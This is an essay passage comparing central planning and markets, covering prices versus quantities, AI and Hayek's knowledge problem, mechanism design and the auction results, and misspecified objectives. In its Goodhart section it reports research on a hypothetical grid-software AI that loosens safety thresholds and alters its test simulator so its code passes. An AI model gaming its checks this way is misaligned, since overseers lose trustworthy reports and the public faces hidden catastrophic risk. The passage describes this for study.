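| Best change in output | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Change under an order | 0 | 0 |
| Change under a price | −1 | −3 |
| Average advantage of prices | 9 × 2/18 = +1 | 9 × (−2)/2 = −9 |

Neither instrument gets output right. In the first case, the price makes the producer cut slightly too much, which is better than not cutting at all. In the second case, the producer cuts four times too much, and each lost unit is worth more than the one before.

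Weitzman gives an emergency airlift as an example of the second case. Too few planes would mean disaster and extra planes would be useless, so the organisers should order a definite number even if some airlines could supply them more cheaply than others. Specialised ball bearings are similar, because a shortage can leave factories idle all along the production line. Prices work better for a food crop, because it goes almost directly to consumers, and for any good that the centre can buy or sell elsewhere at a fixed price. Weitzman considers orders safer when the centre is unsure how steeply costs rise, because a small mistake in the price can produce a huge mistake in output if costs are nearly flat.

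The advantage of prices also depends on the number of producers. If n similar producers share the output in the second case and their cost shocks are independent, the advantage becomes 4.5 − 13.5/n, which is −9 for one producer, zero for three and +3.15 for ten. With more producers, individual mistakes tend to cancel out in total output, and a common price shifts work towards whichever producer has the lowest costs that day. But if one cause raises everyone's costs together, ten producers behave like one and the figure returns to −9. Orders also do better relative to prices if costs tend to rise when the product is most needed, as when a storm blocks roads and increases the demand for medicine.

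A centre can also fix the total and let producers trade their quotas. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed quotas may still be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when several regulators' decisions affect one another, each should still follow the original rule, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

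### The case that AI favours the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. They use the property-rights theory of the firm, in which ownership matters because contracts cannot cover everything. Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first agree who owns the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds by joining, taken over all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

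A manager who owns her café could run it alone if talks with headquarters failed. That gives her a larger share of whatever her effort adds, so she has more reason to make the effort. The advantage of central ownership is that headquarters can coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of her effort, and α the fraction of the effort's uncoordinated value that she could realise without headquarters.

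The Shapley value gives a weight of 1/6 to what her effort adds when she works with headquarters alone, and 1/2 to what it adds when she works by herself. Together, these terms equal λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership, and the rest of her incentive is the same. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive under central ownership as under local ownership, so central ownership is certain to produce more when this condition holds. If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, a coordination gain of more than 60% would be enough.

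This calculation assumes that headquarters can run a café without the manager's knowledge. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge, the café is worthless to headquarters without her, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that local ownership then produces more. They regard this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. They reply that AI turns such knowledge into data. Walmart's analysts, for instance, can learn from till records what only a local shopkeeper used to know about spare stock and customers' tastes. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the condition on λ applies again.

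Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. If it can handle only K of N cafés, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). In a chain of 100 cafés with α at one fifth, coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than 12 when headquarters can handle ten cafés, but by only about 1.2 when it can handle them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K. (Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also win when coordination gains are smaller.)

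Their evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. But large firms can delegate decisions, so concentrated sales do not prove that decision-making has become more centralised. Much of this growth also happened before generative AI. In a more direct test, Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop, which failed to make a profit.

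The model addresses Hayek's argument about dispersed data, and about tacit knowledge to the extent that machines can learn it from recordings. It largely leaves out discovery, because the cafés and what they can produce are fixed from the start. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that AI finds patterns no human could, such as the structures of proteins, but finding a pattern in data is different from learning whether customers will buy something that nobody has yet tried to sell.

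The model also measures what the firm's members produce together in normal conditions. It leaves out customers, rivals and shocks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves note that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods, when fast reactions to local information are valuable. Hayek thought such turbulence was normal in an economy.

### What the critics dispute

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, accepts that AI can process information far better than people can, but argues that some knowledge exists only in the context of market exchange. He applies this to companies as well as states. A company can plan internally because outside markets supply it with prices. The café chain can look up what flour costs, but a planner who had replaced every market could not. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, adds that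 AI can simulate prices, but that real prices depend on people who own property and can make a profit or a loss. Both papers defend the claims about tacit knowledge and discovery.

The argument from tacit knowledge is the weaker of the two. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the concept, argued that no theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, yet some cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute acknowledges this but distinguishes driving from social judgement. In its example, a bank manager senses from a borrower's posture and the rhythm of his speech that something is wrong. A model trained on such meetings would learn only from what somebody chose to record, which might include the transcript and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake. These omissions are a real source of error, but the essay does not compare the manager's decisions with a model's, so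 it does not establish that she would make better loans.

The economist Daron Acemoglu raised related doubts in Project Syndicate in 2023, two years before Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper. Like Davidson, he argues that Hayek was concerned with creating information and adapting to change as well as processing existing data, so his reply also rests on tacit knowledge and discovery. His other objection is about power. He argues that Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Better data would not have saved the victims, because their welfare was not his objective. This objection would stand even if AI answered all three of Hayek's claims.

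Acemoglu also questions whether markets will keep knowledge dispersed. A few large companies lead AI development, and he can imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same model. Buyers and sellers who relied on one model could make the same mistake at the same time, much as a shared cost shock makes Weitzman's ten producers behave like one. He concludes that keeping decisions decentralised may require regulation.

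Brennan McDavid, Lynne Kiesling and David Chassin argue in *Markets, agency, and trust* (2026) that AI agents move the knowledge problem instead of solving it. On her blog, Knowledge Problem, Kiesling describes a household whose agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight. Prices still bring together dispersed information about supply and demand, but people now have to tell the agent what they want, which they often cannot specify in advance. They learn some of their preferences only when they see a result they dislike. On this view, machines help with dispersed data, but tacit and undiscovered knowledge is still a problem when people instruct their agents.

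More capable agents may also make the problem harder to notice, because a household that gets a lower bill may not ask how the agent achieved it. Checking every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating, so Kiesling and her co-authors want designers to treat trust as an engineering requirement, with audits, overrides and safe fallback settings. In their own system, thermostats, batteries and cars compete by bidding in a local electricity market. A central optimiser that relied on the same agents for each household's preferences would receive the same misunderstandings and build them into everyone's allocation.

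## Why participants may mislead a central optimiser

People could report much of what a planner needs to know, but they may gain by lying. In Pigou's two-road example, the central optimiser assigns 500 of 1,000 drivers to the slower road. If it gives the faster road to drivers who say they are in a hurry, all 1,000 have a reason to say so.

Participants can gain by exaggerating their needs even when a centre rations a resource without prices. Suppose a warehouse has 100 units of space and two firms need 60 each. A centre that divides the space in proportion to requests gives each firm 50. If one firm asks for 120 instead, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) simulates a planner in this position and finds that ignoring strategic reports does the most harm when scarcity is moderate. When there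 is plenty for everyone, a participant gains very little by exaggerating.

A different rule removes the incentive. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), each participant should receive the smaller of its request and a cap that depends only on what the others request. In the warehouse, each firm's cap could be 50, or whatever the other firm leaves if that is more. A firm that asks for 120 then still gets 50. But this rule doesn't account for which firm would gain more from the extra space. To find out, the centre has to ask what the space is worth to each firm, and it usually needs payments to get honest answers.

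### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is each participant's best choice. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the truth is best whatever the others report. In a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism, it is best on average for a participant who expects the others to be honest and knows how likely their possible values are.

When buyers and sellers bargain, each may misstate what a good is worth to them, and they can miss a trade that would benefit both. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which a seller and a buyer each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each trader knows only their own number. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee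 and Samuelson found, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for 51.7 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers 48.3. They don't trade, although a trade would have gained them a total of 20.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses this game to illustrate the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any game, a coordinator could instead ask each player in confidence for their true value, work out what they would have done in the game, and carry out the result. Nobody would gain by lying to the coordinator, because in equilibrium nobody gains by acting as if they had a different value. In the bargaining example, the traders can be honest because the coordinator shades their prices for them, ordering a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25.

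This lets economists check only the truthful procedures when proving that no procedure can achieve a certain result. The proof then covers bargaining, auctions and central planning, provided the coordinator follows its own rules.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, makes honesty the best policy whatever the others report. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, set it out for auctions. In general it has four steps:

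1. Each participant reports what every possible allocation is worth to it.
2. The centre chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. For each participant, the centre computes the highest total that the others could have reached without it.
4. The centre subtracts what the others get in the chosen allocation, and charges the participant the difference.

Each participant therefore pays for the loss its presence causes the others, much as a toll on Pigou's narrow road charges drivers for the delay they cause. If two people bid 10 and 8 for a single item, the higher bidder wins and pays 8.

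To see why honesty is best, let αᵢ be the total from step 3 for participant i. After paying, i is left with:

(i's true value for the allocation) + (the others' reported values for it) − αᵢ

No report from i can change αᵢ, so i does best if the centre maximises the sum of the first two terms. An honest report makes the centre do that.

In the trade that failed, the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. Under the mechanism, the buyer pays 40, because without her the seller would keep an item worth 40 to him. The seller's charge is 0 − 60, because the buyer would get nothing without him and gets an item worth 60 with him, so he receives 60. The centre collects 40, pays out 60, and must find the other 20 elsewhere.

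The buyer pays 40 if she reports any value above 40, and if she reported less she would lose a purchase that leaves her 20 better off. If the centre had instead set the price halfway between the two reports, she could have cut it from 50 to 42.5 by claiming a value of 45. Under VCG, each trader receives the whole gain of 20, so each wants the trade to happen exactly when it is worthwhile. But the trade creates a total gain of only 20, so the centre has to pay the other 20 itself.

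William Vickrey recognised in 1961 that an agency running such a scheme would pay suppliers more than it collected from buyers. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, adds that a tax or an overhead charge must cover the shortfall. Either would reduce efficiency, and the claim that VCG is efficient does not account for that loss.

### Trading without a subsidy

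Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer mechanism avoids the problem. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer who care only about their average gain. Each trader's value for the item is private and independent of the other's, every value within its range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism can meet all four of the following requirements: it is Bayesian incentive-compatible, it needs no outside subsidy, no trader who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part, and the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

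If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an efficient mechanism needs an average subsidy of at least 16.7 per meeting, including meetings without a trade. The table compares four arrangements for these traders.

| Arrangement | When they trade | Do 40 and 60 trade? | Share of possible gains achieved | Average outside money per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Value exceeds cost | Yes | 100% | 16.7 paid in |
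| Best mechanism without a subsidy | Value exceeds cost by at least 25 | No | 84% | 0 |
| Fixed price of 50 | Both accept the price | Yes | 75% | 0 |
| Broker who maximises profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 50 | No | 50% | 4.2 taken out |

The bargaining game achieves the 84% in the second row. So in this example, a centre without outside money can't improve on what two self-interested traders can reach by themselves. A centre that runs the exchange for its own profit does much worse, because it has to block worthwhile trades to make money.

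The theorem has limits. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe an earlier mechanism that is efficient and needs no subsidy, but some participants expect to lose by joining it. A government or an employer that can compel people to take part could use it, at the expense of those participants. A milder option is to ask people to join before they know their own values. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) cites a proof that efficient mechanisms can then avoid a deficit. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that a trader's wealth has no effect on what the item is worth to them. It shows that efficient trade is then possible in some cases, for example when traders' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information.

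### Collusion, false names and computational shortcuts

VCG guarantees honesty only when participants act separately. If the seller in the example reports a cost of 0 and the buyer reports a value of 100, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives 100, and they can split the money. Rothkopf describes a similar danger in electricity markets, where a supplier and a user connected to the grid at the same point could both inflate their quantities and collect more from the grid operator.

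Bidders can also collude against a seller. Charging the winner the second-highest bid makes honest bidding safe, but it also makes collusion stable. Suppose two people value an item at $100 and $90, and the first bribes the second not to bid above $10. In a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid, the first must bid $10 to get the low price, so the second can break the deal by bidding $11. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, the first can safely bid $100, and the second gains nothing by breaking the deal.

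Auctions of several items have further weaknesses. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine a sale of two radio licences. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others will each pay $2 billion for one. VCG gives a licence to each of the latter two, which is efficient, but charges them nothing. Each winner pays nothing because the other bidders could get a total value of only $2 billion, whether they had both licences or just one.

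Now suppose that a licence is worth only $0.5 billion to each of the smaller bidders. They should lose, but if both bid $2 billion, they win and pay nothing. The licences then produce $1 billion of value instead of $2 billion. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names. None of this can happen if every bidder regards the licences as substitutes, so that losing one never makes the other less valuable. The problems return if even one bidder wants the licences only as a pair.

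The centre may also be unable to compute the best allocation. VCG requires it to solve the allocation problem once with everybody included and then again with each winner left out in turn, and with many items even one solution may take too long. Nisan and Ronen (2011) proved in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that replacing the exact solution with essentially any reasonable approximation in these auctions removes the incentive to be honest.

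For example, firm A values two loading slots at 10 but has no use for just one, while firms B and C each value one slot at 8. The best allocation serves B and C, for a total of 16. A centre that saves time by accepting the largest bids first gives both slots to A. If B claims 11, the centre accepts B's bid and then C's. B is charged the 10 that A would otherwise have received minus the 8 that C now receives, so B pays 2 for a slot worth 8. The lie happens to improve the allocation, but the centre can no longer treat bids as true values. Nisan and Ronen partly remedy this by letting participants propose improvements to the algorithm's result, so that they have less need to influence it with false bids.

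Bidding honestly can also hurt a participant outside the mechanism. Rothkopf imagines a contractor who wins a public project with an honest bid of $100 million when the next bid is $150 million. The contractor is paid $150 million, and if the bids are public, unions, banks and licensing boards all know that the contractor has $50 million to spare. The contractor would have been wiser to bid higher. Rothkopf knew of no commercial use of the general VCG mechanism in 2007, though by 2014 Facebook was using it to sell advertisements.

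### What the designer assumes about beliefs

Mechanisms that make honesty the best strategy only on average depend on what participants believe about one another. In the bargaining example, the coordinator sets the price at one third of the sum of the seller's reported cost, the buyer's reported value and 50. A buyer with a value of 60 should report it truthfully if she thinks every cost from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If she learns that the seller's cost is 10, she would pay 40 by reporting truthfully but only 31.7 by claiming a value of 35.

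The economist Robert Wilson criticised mechanism design in the 1980s for relying on this kind of shared knowledge. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris made the criticism precise by asking which goals a designer can achieve whatever participants believe. They show that, if payments are unrestricted, these are exactly the goals achievable by a mechanism in which nobody would regret an honest report after learning everyone else's information. This equivalence can fail when payments have to balance.

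Such robustness reduces the gains from trade. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) explains that a voluntary mechanism for one buyer and one seller must be a fixed price to be strategy-proof and balance its payments exactly. With evenly spread values, a fixed price of 50 achieves 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the mechanism built on correct beliefs. Traders have no reason to lie about whether they accept a fixed price, even if the designer was wrong about their values. But a wrong guess can still prevent trade, because nobody trades at a price of 50 if every seller's cost is above 50.

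### The operator's own honesty

The centre may also break its own rules. Suppose a bidder offers $100 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the auctioneer charges $99. The bidder may not be able to tell whether the second-highest bid was $99 or $60. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) reports that an auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot. It also quotes an industry newsletter on online advertising auctions in which the operators raised the minimum price after seeing the bids.

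Akbarpour and Li define an auction as credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules, given that she can break them only in ways that no single bidder could detect. They compare credibility with two other properties. A static auction takes sealed bids in one round, and a strategy-proof auction makes honesty best for bidders. They prove that no auction has all three properties under these conditions:

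- The auctioneer sells one item, and wants revenue.
- The auction is one that maximises expected revenue, and only the winner pays.
- Bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution, which meets a technical condition called regularity.
- The auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately.

Three familiar auctions each have two of the properties. All of them include the minimum price that maximises revenue.

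| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sealed bids, winner pays second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending bids | No | Yes | Yes |

The conflict arises because bidders will be honest only if the price depends on other people's bids. An auctioneer who has seen every bid can then lie to the winner about what the others bid. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer does not know how high the last remaining bidder would go, so a fake bid may drive that bidder away and lose the sale. This risk deters her only if the minimum price already maximises revenue. If the minimum is lower, she gains by inventing bids up to the revenue-maximising level.

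The result also exposes a weakness in the revelation principle. A coordinator who collects everyone's true values in one step learns what she needs to cheat them, so asking for less information over several rounds can protect participants better. The conflict remains even when the operator is partly benevolent, since Akbarpour and Li note that their results would need only small changes if the auctioneer cared about both revenue and welfare.

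If the seller's own cost is private, even fewer auctions are credible. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that the best auction in which winners pay their own bids then stops being credible, while the ascending auction still works. If everyone announced their bids publicly and at the same time, the auctioneer would have nothing to misstate. Bidders can get similar protection from cryptography by publishing locked bids before anyone opens them. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes auctions of this type that achieve all three properties, for certain value distributions and limits on who can win together.

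### When there are many traders

False reports matter much less in a large market for one good. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied a double auction, in which buyers and sellers submit bids and the operator sets the price that balances supply and demand. With m buyers and m sellers, each trader's misreporting shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the inefficiency at least as fast as 1/m².

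The share of gains lost falls faster than the misreporting because shading a bid slightly blocks only trades that were barely worthwhile. If traders shade by about 1/m, only a few are close enough to the market price to miss a trade, and each missed trade would have yielded a gain of less than about 1/m. Total gains grow with m, so the share lost falls as 1/m².

A fixed price would be less efficient in such a market. The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* reports that inefficiency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m under a fixed price. When a market grows a hundredfold, the bound on inefficiency falls by a factor of 10 under a fixed price and by a factor of 10,000 under the double auction. In a large market, tolerating a little dishonesty therefore loses much less efficiency than preventing it with a fixed price.

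This result assumes independent private values and many separate traders, so it offers little reassurance when only three carriers can handle an unusual delivery, or when a hundred landlords follow one pricing program. An operator also computes the price in a double auction, so the result supports central computation as much as competition, as long as no participant is large enough to affect the outcome much.

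Participants still act in their own interest when a centre makes the decisions. Drivers who can't choose their road can exaggerate their hurry, and hospitals can withhold the patients who are easiest to match from a kidney exchange designed to save as many people as possible. A centre with money to spend can reward honesty, and one that can compel people to take part can override their objections, but either power gives participants more reason to ask what the operator itself stands to gain.

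## What happens when the central objective is wrong

A central coordinator can do harm by maximising the wrong objective, even if it knows every relevant fact, receives honest reports and has everyone's obedience. An instruction to benefit all stakeholders doesn't specify what to maximise, because there are several ways to combine their payoffs into a welfare function.

### Sum, product or minimum

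Suppose a centre must choose one of three plans that affect three stakeholders.

| Plan | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| B | 8, 7, 4 | 19 | **224** | 4 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

Plan A gives the highest sum of stakeholders' payoffs, plan B the highest product and plan C the highest minimum. All three rules count every stakeholder, so requiring that everyone be counted doesn't decide between the plans. Pareto efficiency doesn't either, because any switch makes somebody worse off. Designers of learned tax planners for simulated economies also have to choose among such rules.

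The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for the sum in the 1950s. In the first, a person chooses a plan without knowing which stakeholder they will be, with an equal chance of being each. Plan A then has an average payoff of 7, compared with 6.3 for B and 5 for C. The second argument is a theorem. Suppose that every stakeholder, and the centre on their behalf, ranks gambles by average utility, and that the centre is indifferent between two options whenever all the stakeholders are. The centre's welfare function must then be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities. The theorem does not require the weights to be equal, so he also needed the first argument.

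The main objection, which the philosopher John Rawls pressed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that maximising the sum treats separate people as if they were one. A gambler who picks A accepts a one-in-three risk of getting 1 for a two-in-three chance of getting 10. But once the centre has picked A, the third stakeholder gets 1 for certain, and the others' gains do not compensate that stakeholder. A defender of the sum can reply that if a payoff of 1 is so bad, its utility should be a lower number. Maximising the minimum has its own difficulty, because the centre would choose C even over a plan with payoffs of 1,000, 1,000 and 4.9.

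The choice also depends on how the centre measures payoffs. If it records the third stakeholder's payoffs as numbers ten times larger, the choice changes to C when maximising the sum and to A when maximising the minimum. Maximising the product still selects B, because all three products grow tenfold. However, the product rule depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff changes its choice to A, whose product is 4,400, while the next-highest is 4,284.

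### Interests the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximises an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the machine from raising all of them indefinitely.

Their example is a recommender system for online content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being and gradually shifts resources towards revenue and engagement.

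| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| What the system maximises | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| What the designers care about | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first, the system's score and the designers' welfare rise together. Welfare then falls below its starting level while the score keeps rising, so designers who watch only the score would not notice the decline.

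The omitted attributes fall because lowering them frees resources for the attributes in the objective. If diversity is above its minimum, for example, the machine can raise its score by lowering diversity slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue. It can keep raising its score this way until every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may be harmless if that minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes welfare below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. This can happen when further gains in an attribute bring less and less welfare for the resources they use. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result then holds whichever attributes the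 designers leave out and however the machine searches.

The depot scheduler from earlier sections may therefore harm the residents of the access road, not just ignore them. If night deliveries raise profits even slightly, the scheduler will keep adding them until a noise limit or another constraint stops it.

Small errors in the weights can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an objective that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards a goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the agent can try again only after 1,000 periods, so it averages about 0.1 points per period. If the objective also gives 5 points per period at the intermediate step, the agent does best by staying there and never reaching the goal.

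### Selection on error

Even with the right objective, a centre has to estimate how well each option would serve it. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one the centre has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates are correct on average.

Suppose ten options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by 1.54 on average. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 2.5 for 100 options and about 4.9 for a million.

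Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers options of unequal value too. Compare the chosen option with the one that is truly best:

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or the centre would not have chosen it.
2. Its true value is no higher than the best option's true value.
3. The centre therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one, and the latter error averages zero.

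Overestimating the winner need not lead to a bad choice. If all ten options are equally good, the centre is disappointed but could not have done better. The curse does more harm when the centre understands some options better than others. Suppose the centre knows that one familiar option is worth 1, and it estimates the value of untested options, all actually worth 0, with the same errors as before. Its decisions then get worse as it searches more widely. It wrongly prefers an untested option 29% of the time when there are two, 82% of the time when there are ten, and almost always when there are 100.

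Errors that all the estimates share do less damage. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. A mistake in that estimate tends to raise or lower every plan's value together, so it has less influence on which plan is chosen.

The same problem affects AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers performance by one unit, where the test error has a standard deviation of one unit. If the system accepts the change only when the test shows an improvement, the test overstates the effect of an accepted change by about 1.53 units on average. The system therefore records an average gain of about half a unit when performance has fallen by one.

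A centre can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average of all the options. If true values vary as much as the errors do, it should halve each estimate's distance from that average. Ben-Haim asks how a decision-maker would know how much true values vary. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) estimate this from Meta's experiments with product changes and adjust the correction for each experiment. They report less bias than with existing methods. The right correction also depends on whether the aim is to choose the best option or to estimate how much the chosen one is worth, a distinction made in *Valuing Winners* (2026).

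### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it hard, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalised the idea to any measure that becomes a target.

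A central optimiser can end up selecting for errors in its objective. If a score equals true value plus an error, choosing the highest score favours both high value and large positive errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on which of the two dominates. When extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, a very high score still indicates a good option. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and can then become harmful. For example, suppose one warehouse report in 100,000 contains a typing error that multiplies the reported output by 1,000. A centre comparing ten warehouses will probably choose a good one, but a centre comparing a million will probably choose one whose report contains a typing error.

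The recommender produced the same result without any measurement errors. Revenue and engagement stopped indicating overall welfare because the system raised them at the expense of everything else.

An optimiser may also tamper with the measure of its own performance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Recorded outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

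### Tuning for expected shocks

Even an objective that includes everything that matters can rest on the wrong forecast. Carlson and Doyle show in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that a system designed to withstand expected shocks can become extremely sensitive to unexpected ones.

One model represents a forest as a square grid in which each cell is empty or contains a tree. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. In a dense forest planted at random, most trees are connected, so one spark can burn nearly everything. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. In a forest planned this way on a 32 by 32 grid, trees still covered more than 90% of the cells after an average spark.

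The planner puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken areas of trees where they are rare. If the pattern of sparks changes, fires start in those large areas. One tree in a firebreak can also let a fire through, whereas one extra tree makes almost no difference in a randomly planted forest.

The trade-off can be calculated for a simpler forest, a strip of land with 500 trees in the west and 500 in the east. The planner can divide it into 12 sections, and a spark burns the whole section it hits. The planner expects 90% of sparks to land in the west, but the pattern may reverse.

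| Sections in west and east | Average trees lost, as forecast | Average trees lost if the pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 67 | 156 |
| 8 and 4 | 69 | 119 |
| 7 and 5 | 74 | 97 |
| 6 and 6 | 83 | 83 |

The first layout performs best if the forecast is right but worst if it is wrong. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often accept less than peak performance to protect against such surprises. Here, moving one section from west to east loses about 2 more trees if the forecast is right and saves 37 if it is wrong.

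Carlson and Doyle see similar fragility in power grids and computer networks, but they stress that their model does not realistically represent any particular system. The model shows that optimisation can create this fragility, but it does not establish how often this happens.

### Whether competition does better

In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues divided a larger model forest of 16,384 cells among different numbers of owners, from a single owner, who acts as a central planner, to one per cell. Each owner planted trees to maximise the number that survived on their own land, minus the cost of planting. Lightning was most common in one corner.

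A single planner concentrated the firebreaks near that corner. Sixteen owners spread them almost evenly across the forest, because owners far from the corner protected themselves from fires on their neighbours' land. When lightning struck elsewhere instead, forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners were much less fragile than the single planner's. Below 256 owners, total welfare under the original lightning pattern also stayed fairly close to the optimum.

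With thousands of owners, welfare collapsed when planting was free. An owner with a single cell gains nothing from leaving it empty, so in equilibrium almost every cell has a tree and one strike can burn the whole forest. Large fires also became more common as the number of owners increased, even in the range where the forest was less fragile to changes in where lightning struck.

The owners did not foresee that lightning would start striking in different places. Their firebreaks helped because self-interest had led them to prepare for fires spreading from neighbouring land. A planner who doubted the forecast could have chosen a similar layout, perhaps with less wasted land.

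Competitive firms also optimise an imperfect measure, profit, which omits noise on the access road just as the scheduler's objective does. Competition may increase the pressure to ignore that noise, since a carrier that refuses to deliver at night can lose business to one that agrees.

Competition has the advantage that firms' mistakes can differ. Suppose any given objective has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If one centre serves ten towns, there is a 10% chance that all ten suffer. If ten firms with independently chosen objectives serve one town each, an average of one town still suffers, but the chance that all ten suffer together is one in ten billion. People in an affected town can also see that other towns are doing better, a comparison they lack when a single centre serves every town.

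Competition loses this advantage when firms share the same flaw, as when competing landlords follow the same rent-setting software. The advantage also doesn't apply to externalities, because every firm's profit leaves out the effects on the same people.

Leaving helps only people who have an alternative. A customer can switch to another carrier, but a resident kept awake by trucks cannot stop the noise that way. If firms can leave a central scheduler for a rival one, its operator faces some of the same pressure to correct mistakes that carriers do.

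### Remedies and what they cost

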